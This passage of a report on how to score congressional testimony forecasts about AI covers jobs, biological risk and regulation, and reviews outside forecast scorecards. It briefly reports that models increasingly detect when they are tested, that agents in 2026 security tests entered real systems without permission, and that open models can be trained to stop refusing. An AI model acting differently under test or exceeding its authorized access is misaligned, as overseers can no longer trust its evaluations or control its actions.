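| Tyrance Billingsley, Black Tech Street | As many as 4.3 million well-paid technology jobs will be vacant | 2030 |
| Josh Lannin, Workday | 85% of the jobs of 2030 do not exist yet | 2030 |
| Bradford Newman, Baker McKenzie | Up to 800 million workers worldwide may lose their jobs to AI | 2030 |
| Mary Kate Morley Ryan, Accenture | Language models will affect 40% of all working hours | None |
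| Mary Kate Morley Ryan, Accenture | Accenture will double its data and AI staff to 80,000 | 31 October 2026 |

Most of these claims are no more precise than Altman's, though they appear to be. "As many as" and "up to" set only an upper limit, so Newman's forecast would be correct whether 800 million jobs were lost or none. Newman was quoting his own 2018 article, which relied on a McKinsey study from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Lannin was also repeating someone else's estimate and warned that it "may be bullish". His forecast could still come true, but only with an extraordinary change in the kinds of work people do.

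Accenture's headcount can settle Morley Ryan's last claim. But the plan allowed the company to reach 80,000 partly by buying other firms and retraining its own staff, so the total would not show how many jobs AI had created.

Morley Ryan's written statement is more useful on how automation might affect employment. Accenture and the World Economic Forum had divided one customer service job into 13 tasks. They judged that AI could fully automate four and help with five, while people would still do most of the other four. An employer could then cut staff or serve more customers with the same staff. The effect on employment depends partly on how much more customers buy when the service becomes cheaper, which nobody can learn from a list of tasks.

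Two other forecasts from the same week came from a closed AI Insight Forum, not a hearing. ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With in the US Senate AI Insight* (2023) reports a speaker's argument that job losses were likely to be "very manageable". The economist Anton Korinek urged senators to prepare for advanced AI's effects on the workforce (*Anton Korinek's statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, 2023).

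The best-known forecast about jobs was also made outside testimony, in a May 2025 interview. Amodei said AI could wipe out roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites this prediction. It includes a quantity and a deadline, which none of the three witnesses in May 2023 gave.

### What the usual figures miss

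The unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey that asks people whether they have work or are looking for it. It was 4.0% in November 2026, within half a percentage point of the rate when Altman testified. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) reports that payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, a change too small for a survey of employers to distinguish from zero. These figures are strong evidence against mass unemployment, but they don't show why anyone lost a job. They also don't show whether people are in the work they wanted, since a graduate who hoped to write software but works in a shop counts as employed.

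They can also hide a fall in hiring, because a company can stop recruiting without laying anyone off. In November, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported that AI's effects might be appearing as slower hiring instead of rising unemployment. Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland supports this. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI can do, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, though they were not losing jobs faster.

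Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count depends on what companies say publicly, and executives may blame AI for cuts that followed a bad year or avoid mentioning it for fear of criticism. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend, so the AI boom may have created more construction jobs than the number of layoffs companies have attributed to AI.

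Surveys of AI use show how widely it has spread but not whether it replaces workers. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, November 2026). Some of them may be using AI to do more work, while others may be helping to train AI that will replace them.

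Unemployment insurance claims are another source. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses them to follow job losses related to AI in California. Claims record actual job losses, but people generally need a work history to qualify, so a graduate who never got a first job does not appear.

Witnesses recognised these gaps. Lannin asked senators to modernise federal labour data, which he said gave limited insight into the skills employers wanted. A researcher told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the tools for studying AI and work were "clearly outdated", according to openparliament.ca.

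### Young workers in the payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study, has the most detailed evidence of a change. It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, and follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, and compares employment across the groups at each age.

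Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose about 6%.

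The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations. Those already employed were no more likely to leave their jobs than before. Employment fell where people mostly used AI to do a task for them, and held steady or grew where they mostly used it as an aid. The team suggests that AI replaces knowledge people learn from textbooks more easily than knowledge they gain from experience, which would explain why older workers' jobs were safer.

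Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and their checks give reasons for doubt. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, whose prospects may have worsened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. When the team compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, an 18% gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank to 9%. But this adjustment could also remove some of AI's effect, because AI may harm graduates' prospects by doing what they learned at college.

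Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. They gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The loss had cancelled out the earlier gain by November 2022. The remaining 17 points are harder to explain as the end of a boom.

The most serious doubt is whether ADP's clients resemble the whole economy, since they include too many large firms and exposed occupations. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2% in the ADP records but only 2.2% in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which was within the survey's margin of error.

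SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so it can't explain any decline that began earlier. *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, a review for Brookings, called claims of harm to particular groups premature.

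### Why Yale found stability

The Budget Lab at Yale looked for a much broader change, reasoning that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the most vulnerable occupations. Its researchers found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch (their Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*). The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had hardly changed, and exposed workers did not make up a growing share of the unemployed (NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*).

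In June 2026, *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the Yale team still saw no major unemployment from AI and found its effect similar to that of the early internet.

The Stanford and Yale results can be reconciled. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the Stanford sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. If employment in those jobs had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, the whole sample would have had at most about 1.2% more jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). A difference that small could easily go undetected in a study of all workers. Yale's result is therefore weak evidence about people starting their careers, though it is good evidence against a general collapse.

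The studies seem to conflict on one point, whether people from highly exposed occupations were staying unemployed for longer. Yale found that they were not, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, but Kaymak found that they were taking longer to get work.

Two studies of new graduates also had different results. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among the graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when it included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Some of the difference may come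 from what each study measured, because taking a worse job lowers a graduate's earnings without adding to unemployment.

### Scoring the forecasts of May 2023

Altman's forecast that GPT-4 would automate away some jobs almost certainly came true if a "job" means one person's post, since one company replacing one copywriter with GPT-4 would be enough. Had he put the chance at 99%, his Brier score would be 0.0001, which is close to perfect, but anyone else at the hearing could have earned the same score by making the same forecast. Goldman's count supports him only loosely, because the companies blamed AI in general and not GPT-4. If he meant that whole occupations would disappear, these studies don't support the forecast, since none of them reports an occupation that has.

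The forecast of "far greater jobs" cannot be scored, because "greater" could mean better paid, more numerous or more satisfying, and nobody can say when the economy will have reached "the other side". If a critic points to young workers' troubles in 2026, a defender can always reply that the change is not over. Pay data help little in scoring the forecast so far, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only small differences in base salary between exposed and unexposed occupations.

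His forecast of a "significant impact" cannot be scored either, because a 19% shortfall for one group of young workers may be significant to a careers adviser but not to a central bank. Montgomery's claim about every job has no deadline, and a job can change even if the person doing it never uses AI. Marcus's remark has no deadline either, so employment growth since 2023 does not refute a warning that might concern the next century.

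Each witness could have made a testable forecast by adding a little detail. The dates, thresholds and probabilities below are invented examples, not guesses at what the witnesses believed.

| Words used in May 2023 | A version that someone could score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 will "entirely automate away some jobs" | By May 2026, the number of American telemarketers will be at least 20% below its previous ten-year trend (60%) |
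| "Far greater jobs" | By May 2033, at least 5% of workers will be in occupations missing from the government's 2023 list, with median pay above the national median (70%) |
| AI will "change every job" | By May 2028, at least 90% of employees will tell Gallup that they use AI at work (40%) |
| "This one's gonna be different" | In May 2033, the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job will be at least five percentage points lower than in May 2023 (15%) |

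None of these versions requires proof that AI caused the change. That makes them easier to score but less informative, because a recession could also put people out of work. Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations reduces this problem, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now regularly updates its *Canaries dashboard*, which a witness could name as the test.

The score can still depend on which data are used. Suppose a witness in 2023 had given a 70% chance that, by 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations would fall at least 10% behind that in the least exposed. The witness's Brier score would be 0.09 using the ADP records and 0.49 using the American Community Survey.

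## When the ability arrives but the harm does not

Many verdicts on alarming forecasts depend on whether the forecast is scored on capability arrival, the point at which AI systems can do what the witness described, or on realized harm, which is damage in the world to which AI contributed. Models gained much of the biological knowledge Amodei described, but Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* found in early 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened, and none of the misuse cases that Anthropic published later that year was an attack. How strongly the absence of attacks counts against the warning depends on how likely an attack would have been if the warning was right.

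### The steps between ability and harm

To start an epidemic with AI's help, a person needs access to a capable model, the intent to do harm, enough skill to act on the model's answers, and materials. The developer's safeguards must also fail, and so must public defences such as policing, checks on synthetic DNA orders, and early detection of outbreaks by doctors.

Intent may be the rarest requirement for causing harm. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related fields every year, but the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. In 2017 scientists rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people, from purchased DNA. Experts have therefore had a worrying ability for years, but no one has used it for a major attack.

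Attackers with intent can still fail at a later step. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, but several attempts with biological agents such as anthrax failed before it turned to sarin, a nerve agent. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people, and a more effective release could have killed hundreds.

Many would-be attackers also give up. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated that of lone attackers willing to spend a month on a biological weapon, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. A model that cuts a two-year job to one year would therefore help few of them.

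### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. They compare a world in which AI can give a beginner serious help with one in which it can't.

| Step | Without the ability | With the ability |
|---|---|---|
| People who seriously try each year | 10 | 10 |
| Share who get useful help from a model | 0% | 40% |
| Average chance of making the pathogen | 1% | 4.6% |
| Chance of getting materials without being stopped | 30% | 30% |
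| Chance that public defences fail and a major outbreak follows | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of at least one such outbreak in three years | 1.8% | 8.0% |

The 40% comes from assuming that 80% of the people trying can get access to a capable model and that its safeguards fail half the time. Help from the model raises a person's chance of making the pathogen from 1% to 10%. Since 40% get help and 60% don't, the average chance is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6%. Multiplying this by the probabilities of the last two steps gives each attempt a 0.276% chance of causing an outbreak, and there are 30 attempts in three years.

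In this example, the warning about ability is entirely correct. AI makes a beginner ten times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and more than quadruples the risk of an outbreak. Even so, there is a 92% chance of no outbreak within three years.

### How much three quiet years show

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose a senator starts out 50% confident that the ability has arrived, and then sees three years without an outbreak. The chance of that calm is 92.0% if the ability has arrived and 98.2% if it has not, so the senator's new confidence should be

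(0.5 × 0.920) / (0.5 × 0.920 + 0.5 × 0.982) ≈ 0.48

Three years without the harm reduce the senator's confidence by about two percentage points. At this rate, it would take roughly a century without the harm to bring that confidence down to 10%.

The result is very different for a warning that an attack is likely. If the witness had meant a 60% chance of an outbreak within three years, three years without one would cut the senator's confidence in that claim from 50% to 29%. Anyone who took Amodei's spoken words about "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks" as a forecast of actual attacks should therefore have been much less confident in that forecast by July 2026.

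The number of attempts matters too. If a thousand people tried each year instead of ten, the chance of three quiet years would be 17% without the ability and only 0.03% with it, so such a quiet period would almost disprove the warning. Cyberattacks are closer to this case. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that researchers can study a huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks, but fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history.

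Published estimates of the biological risk lead to much the same conclusion as the invented ones. Righetti modelled epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are caused by one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation. In the model, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. Without further precautions, the yearly chance of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%. On these figures, three years without one would lower the senator's confidence from 50% to 49.4%. But the 1.0% estimate has a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%, and at 13% the senator's confidence should fall to about 40%.

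*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts and 22 general forecasters, used a higher threshold of 100,000 deaths and included every human cause. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several specified abilities. Because such events have almost no precedent, specialists' agreement that the risk is small reflects opinion rather than measurement.

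Medical researchers face a similar problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the "rule of three" to surgeons: if none of n patients had a complication, one can be 95% confident that its chance is at most 3/n. If we treat years like patients, we would need 300 years without an attack to conclude with the same confidence that the yearly risk is at most 1%. The rule is too rough to use for three years, but an exact calculation shows that three years without an attack rule out only a yearly risk above 63% at that confidence level.

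Such a wide limit is almost useless for policy. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend starting with an estimate based on everything already known, and warn that deliberately cautious figures can lead to worse decisions. For biological attacks, the starting estimate should use the long record of rare attempts as well as the few years since ChatGPT's release.

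### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning to a legislature is meant to change what people do. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* distinguishes a forecast, which states what will happen, from a projection, which describes what would happen under different human choices. If people respond to a forecast in ways that change the outcome, the forecast can turn out wrong partly because it was made. *Performative paternalism* gives the example of Covid-19 models, which may overestimate how many critical care beds hospitals will need because the public, alarmed by worsening conditions, keeps its distance more than the modellers expected.

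People sometimes call this the prevention paradox, a term the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used for a different problem. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* explains Rose's observation that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each participant, so public support may be weak. AI safeguards have both problems. A biologist notices when a chatbot refuses a harmless question, but nobody can identify the people refusals may have saved.

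A witness who claims that a warning prevented a disaster needs to show what the warning changed and how that stopped an attack, because the absence of an attack isn't enough evidence. If safeguards in the invented example failed 10% of the time instead of half the time, the three-year risk would fall from 8% to about 3%. That would be a valuable reduction, but the chance of three quiet years would rise only from 92% to 97%, so an observer could not tell from three quiet years whether the safeguards had worked.

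Little in the public record suggests that the government prevented an attack. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen purchases. President Trump cancelled the executive order before the requirement took effect, and the deadline for a replacement passed without one. In early 2026, when Klobuchar and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill on the subject, no American company had to screen purchases. If warnings did prevent an attack, they more likely did so through developers' voluntary safeguards.

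Those safeguards also make conditional forecasts hard to score. Amodei's written warning applied only if appropriate safeguards were not in place, and developers did add some. Testers can still measure what a model can do without safeguards. But nobody can ethically release such a model to would-be attackers to find out how many would succeed, so the part of the forecast about harm remains untested.

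### What open models show

Openly released models provide a partial test, because anyone can download one and train it to stop refusing. In July 2023 Bengio told senators that an "immediate fix" was to avoid releasing more large models openly (Hendrix's transcript). Developers kept releasing them, so these models came closer to meeting the condition that nobody adds effective safeguards.

OpenAI's o3 beat most virologists on written questions in April 2025. If open models trailed closed ones by about seven months in biology, as Chinese models did on Epoch AI's general index, anyone could have downloaded a model about as good as o3 from roughly the end of 2025. No known biological attack followed. This is some evidence against the idea that an attack becomes likely as soon as such knowledge is freely available. It is much weaker evidence against a claim about ability, because the period is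 a year at most and the models of mid-2025 had not clearly helped novices in a laboratory.

Because of the same lag, a scorer could not yet use open models to test a warning about the strongest systems of 2026. Some developers also remove dangerous material before release, as Moonshot did with material on cyberattacks, so an open model may lack dangerous abilities as well as refusals. An attempt that fails on a private computer may never become known.

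Specialised biological design tools, which predict or design proteins and other molecules, are mostly open and have few safeguards, but they are hard for beginners to use. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects AI agents to start operating them for people within a few years. If that happens, the absence of harm before then would be a poor guide to the risk.

### Bengio's factor of a hundred

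At the July 2023 hearing, Bengio gave a calculation that the right regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of a hundred". This would be hard to score even with a starting probability and a date. He immediately added that regulation would not reduce the risk to zero, and that bad actors would ignore the rules, so governments also needed research on countermeasures.

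Bengio's claim compares a world with good regulation to one without it, and only one of them will exist. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of rogue AI over 20 years is 10% without regulation and 0.1% with it. If Congress regulates, Bengio's view implies a 99.9% chance that no rogue AI appears in that time, while the view that regulation is useless implies a 90% chance. A senator who began with equal confidence in the two views, and then saw no rogue AI, should become only 53% confident in Bengio's.

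Bengio's claim about regulation can't be scored from any single outcome. If a rogue AI appeared despite the regulation, that would be strong evidence against the claim, but Bengio could reply that he had not promised zero risk or that Congress had not done "the right things". If a rogue AI appeared after Congress did nothing, the claim would still be untested.

Engineers make claims of this size about other dangers. Russell told the hearing that he believed the nuclear industry's standard had once been one major core accident every 10,000 years, and later one every million years, also a hundredfold improvement. By the rule of three, confirming the later standard by observation alone would take three million accident-free years of reactor operation. Russell said the progress came from scientific understanding of materials, designs and redundancy, which allows engineers to show that a design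 meets the standard. He thought the understanding of AI systems was still at a very early stage. Bengio did not show the senators his calculations, so they could not check his assumptions.

### The case against warnings that cannot fail

A witness takes no risk by giving a warning if an attack would confirm it but the absence of one wouldn't count against it. If no attack comes, someone defending the warning can say that the safeguards worked or that the danger is still to come. The problem is worse in the worked example, where it might take a century without an attack to refute the warning.

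In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar objection to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They object that a theory with "no testable predictions about earlier systems" is "functionally unfalsifiable", though they accept that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. The three work at an AI company that critics accuse of endangering the world, which gives them an interest in the argument but does not make it wrong. Early work on biological risk had a similar problem. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies were often speculative or had limited methods, and said that assessing the risk required both a sound account of how AI could cause harm and a reliable way to test it.

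False alarms also do harm. David Manheim suggested leaving material on the microbiology of infectious diseases out of models' training data. He thought the trade-off was probably worthwhile but accepted that it would make models less useful for some research. If the danger is imaginary, that loss hurts scientists and patients without making anyone safer, which was Titus's concern about needless limits.

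A small risk can still justify a large expense. Righetti estimates that the rise in risk from 0.15% to 1.0% would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, even though most years would have none. But the 90% range for total expected deaths with the added abilities is about 1,000 to 305,000 a year. A legislator could use that range to justify either modest precautions or very expensive ones, so legislators still need better evidence.

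### How a warning could fail

A witness can make a warning refutable by naming a leading indicator, something observable that should change before any harm occurs. Righetti names two for biology. One is a randomised trial in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. The other is a study in which a panel of judges gives a high enough score to attack plans made with AI's help. If good trials of new models kept finding no such effect, the warning about ability would lose support.

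Forecasters can also state in advance how much an indicator would change their minds. Before the results of the Active Site laboratory trial were known, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how different results would change their estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak. After seeing the results, the forecasters considered a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% using only the internet, their median estimate of the yearly risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would only slightly more than double their risk estimate, which suggests that they expected the other steps to stop most attackers.

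A reassuring test result may not show how a model behaves in use, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Amodei told senators that testers would probably conclude "at least once" that a model was safe and then discover that it was not. He gave no deadline, so this forecast cannot be scored, but it is a good reason not to rely on a single test.

Near misses can show which steps failed and which one prevented the harm. The break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026 showed that agents could enter real systems without permission, but the companies' control of the computers limited what the agents could do next. Such evidence is useful only if people learn about it. Blumenthal compared AI with aviation, where operators must report failures, and asked whether AI companies should have a similar duty. All three witnesses agreed that they should, and Amodei saw no important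 trade-off with innovation.

Pooling warnings also helps. If ten unrelated warnings each imply an 8% chance of disaster within three years, there is a 43% chance that none comes true. With a hundred such warnings, that chance falls to about 0.02%, so if none came true, it would be strong evidence that the witnesses had exaggerated. Pooling works only if the warnings concern separate events and include probabilities. The probabilities must also be informative. In the Lugar survey of 2005, experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years, a forecast that scores 0.25 whether or not an attack occurs.

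Scoring ability and harm separately prevents a witness from using a correct forecast about one to excuse a mistake about the other. A witness might give a 70% chance that a model will pass a named laboratory test by a certain date, and a 3% chance that an attack will follow within three years. If the model passes and no attack follows, the Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.0009. The second score is weak evidence of skill, because a forecast of zero would have done slightly better. The first is stronger evidence, because the forecast would have scored 0.49 if the model had failed the test. Legislators can also see from the 3% how likely the witness thinks an attack is, which they need to know before deciding how much to spend on preventing one.

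## After the hearing: who checks, and proposals for keeping track

When a hearing ends, nobody has the job of rereading the forecasts made in it. Senators may send written questions, quote a forecast in a later speech or cite it in support of a bill. They can do all this without noting the forecast's deadline or checking the outcome after that date.

### The printed record

Under the rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, each committee "may" have testimony from its hearings printed and bound, but does not have to. The Senate Judiciary Committee did print its May 2023 hearing, but the contents list is organized by speaker and document, so someone looking for predictions has to read the whole volume. Four senators sent written questions. Dick Durbin of Illinois and Blumenthal wrote to all three witnesses,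 John Kennedy of Louisiana to Altman and Marcus, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina only to Altman. The answers fill about 80 pages, most of which are an attachment from Altman.

Written questions are the easiest way to make a vague forecast precise. After the July 2023 hearing, a senator could have asked Amodei for a probability and asked who had to put the "appropriate guardrails" in place, but the printed record contains no such questions.

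Some testimony ends up in bills, mostly as advice. Two earlier panels had told Blumenthal that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post, should not protect AI companies. He and Hawley then introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Senators could accept that advice whether or not any prediction came true. Blumenthal used forecasts as reasons to act quickly. In his July 2023 opening, he cited the supposed two-year timeline for biological dangers just after saying that "the urgency here demands action". A sponsor who uses a forecast this way has little to gain from checking it later.

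### Hawley's test of OpenAI's promises

The clearest known attempt to revisit earlier testimony came in September 2024, at a hearing with former insiders. Hawley said executives had given the subcommittee "all kinds of rosy predictions" about what AI would do for workers and ordinary Americans, and that this hearing would "start to test those promises". He then read out a passage in which Altman had testified that OpenAI tested every new system extensively before release, brought in outside experts and built in safety monitoring. He asked Toner whether that was accurate.

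Toner replied that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but that the real questions were how much was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had (Hendrix's transcript). Toner had already given the example of Microsoft releasing GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the safety board it had set up with OpenAI.

This was a proper check on earlier testimony, but the claim Hawley checked was a description of OpenAI's practices, not a forecast. A former board member could say in 2024 how the company tested its models, but nobody yet knew whether AI would be wonderful for workers, and the executives who predicted this had given no date for it.

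Blumenthal recalled another assurance from Altman, that there would be safeguards and "red teams" to prevent the dangers. Altman gave that assurance in the senator's office, so no public transcript exists to compare with what OpenAI later did.

In other cases, individuals revisited old forecasts. Thierer corrected his own testimony about China, and Lord Strasburger complained about the three-year horizon of the Lords inquiry. Elections make it harder for a committee to revisit forecasts. Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, so Blumenthal no longer chaired the subcommittee in July 2025, the early end of Amodei's forecast range.

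### Why a failed prediction is not perjury

Two federal crimes could apply to a witness who misleads Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) sets out what prosecutors must prove for each. Perjury requires an oath, and the witness must willfully state something important that the witness "does not believe to be true". The general false-statements law does not require an oath, but the witness must know the statement is false and intend to deceive. Both crimes carry up to five years in prison.

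In Congress, the false-statements law covers only administrative matters and committee investigations and reviews. The Congressional Research Service lists hearings among the settings where the law applies, but it seems to cover a hearing held to gather ideas for a bill less clearly than an inquiry into one company's conduct.

Under either law, guilt depends on the witness's state of mind during the testimony. *False Statements and Perjury* (Doyle, 2018) quotes a court's test that the defendant "knew that his statement was false when he made it" or deliberately ignored the likelihood that it was. Nobody can know in advance that a prediction about 2026 is false, so a witness whose honest forecast turns out to be wrong has committed no crime, however badly it misled the committee.

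A witness could still lie about a belief. A chief executive might, for example, tell senators that AI will cause no layoffs while privately expecting to dismiss half the staff. That could be a crime under the wording of the perjury law, which covers statements the witness does not believe, but it would be hard to prove. Prosecutors would need evidence of what the executive really thought, and under the "two-witness rule" they cannot convict someone of this kind of perjury on one person's uncorroborated word. The Supreme Court has also held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it is deliberately misleading. A hedge such as "could" therefore protects a witness legally as well as in scoring, because it is almost always literally true that something could happen.

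A false statement counts as material if it is capable of influencing the committee, and a forecast about mass unemployment plainly is. Prosecutors would not have to show that the lie actually influenced the committee. The law can therefore deter witnesses from inventing evidence or making predictions they don't believe, but it gives an honest witness no reason to make a forecast more careful or exact.

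### What witnesses must disclose

House rules require witnesses from outside government to disclose some of their interests on the *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2021). They must supply a curriculum vitae and list any federal grants or contracts, and any money from foreign governments, that they or the organisation they represent received in the past 36 months in connection with the subject of the hearing. They must also say whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of any organisation with an interest in that subject. The committee should publish this information a day before the witness appears if it can, and no later than a day afterwards. The form includes a warning that knowingly giving false information on it is a crime.

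The House added the question about fiduciary roles in 2021. Sludge (2021), a news site that covers money in politics, gave an example of the gap in disclosure that the question was meant to close. In March 2020 the former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to invest more in NATO, and left one of her other positions off the form.

The rule still leaves out most of what would matter in an AI hearing. Altman would have to list his role at OpenAI, which is already well known. Witnesses still don't have to list shares in an AI company, and a think tank's expert doesn't have to disclose a donation from one, because the rule covers only money from governments. Even for that money, the rule is incomplete. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reviewed the forms that witnesses had filed with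 three committees and concluded that the rule doesn't reveal every potential foreign conflict of interest.

The form applies only in the House, while most of the forecasts about AI came from Senate hearings. Witnesses use it to disclose government contracts, but it has no space to record whether their earlier forecasts to Congress came true.

### Scorecards outside the legislature

Several groups outside government check old forecasts about AI. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how many years it would be until AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each of 32 tasks, such as transcribing speech and writing a hit song. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that ten of the tasks had become possible by early 2023. The researchers' median answers implied about nine, and their Brier score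 was 0.19, better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

That result is respectable but not brilliant. Someone who knew that ten of the 32 would happen, but not which ones, could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.21. The researchers' dates were still informative, since their score would have been 0.26 or 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long or to come 1.5 times as fast. Levermore's method was also a little unfair to them. If they gave a task a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten, the method still used 10% when the check came after five and a half years.

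The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades them. The report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. With half credit for partial hits, the forecasters scored best on what companies would do (75%) and worst on geopolitics and investment (38% each). Many of the predictions marked as misses came true later. In 2018 the forecasters predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

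Larger forecasting projects have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. Open Philanthropy (2023), a charitable funder, checked 69 forecasts it had commissioned from the prediction website Metaculus. Progress on benchmarks was faster than forecast, while growth in computing power and in the number of research papers was slower. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, and by 2025 it knew the answers to 38 of their questions. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. As single forecasts, these would score 0.95 and 0.84.

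Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers could have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. In a December 2024 survey he cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million reward each. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Outside Congress, Marcus had called a much earlier forecast of such results "pure fantasy".

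Todd's review is informal, and he chose which forecasts to include, but he reports his own misses. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He also agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, and he thinks that forecast was right.

Not every forecast underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI reports that in a survey about 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The same respondents did underestimate progress on a hacking benchmark, by 20 percentage points. So legislators should not assume that AI will beat every forecast.

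### Why these scores cannot be compared with testimony

It would be tempting to set a witness's record beside these results and ask who did better. The forecasts differ too much for that.

| Forecasts | What the forecasters gave | Who chose the questions | How they were scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, scored by Levermore | Years for 10%, 50% and 90% chances | The survey's organisers | Brier score of the median answer |
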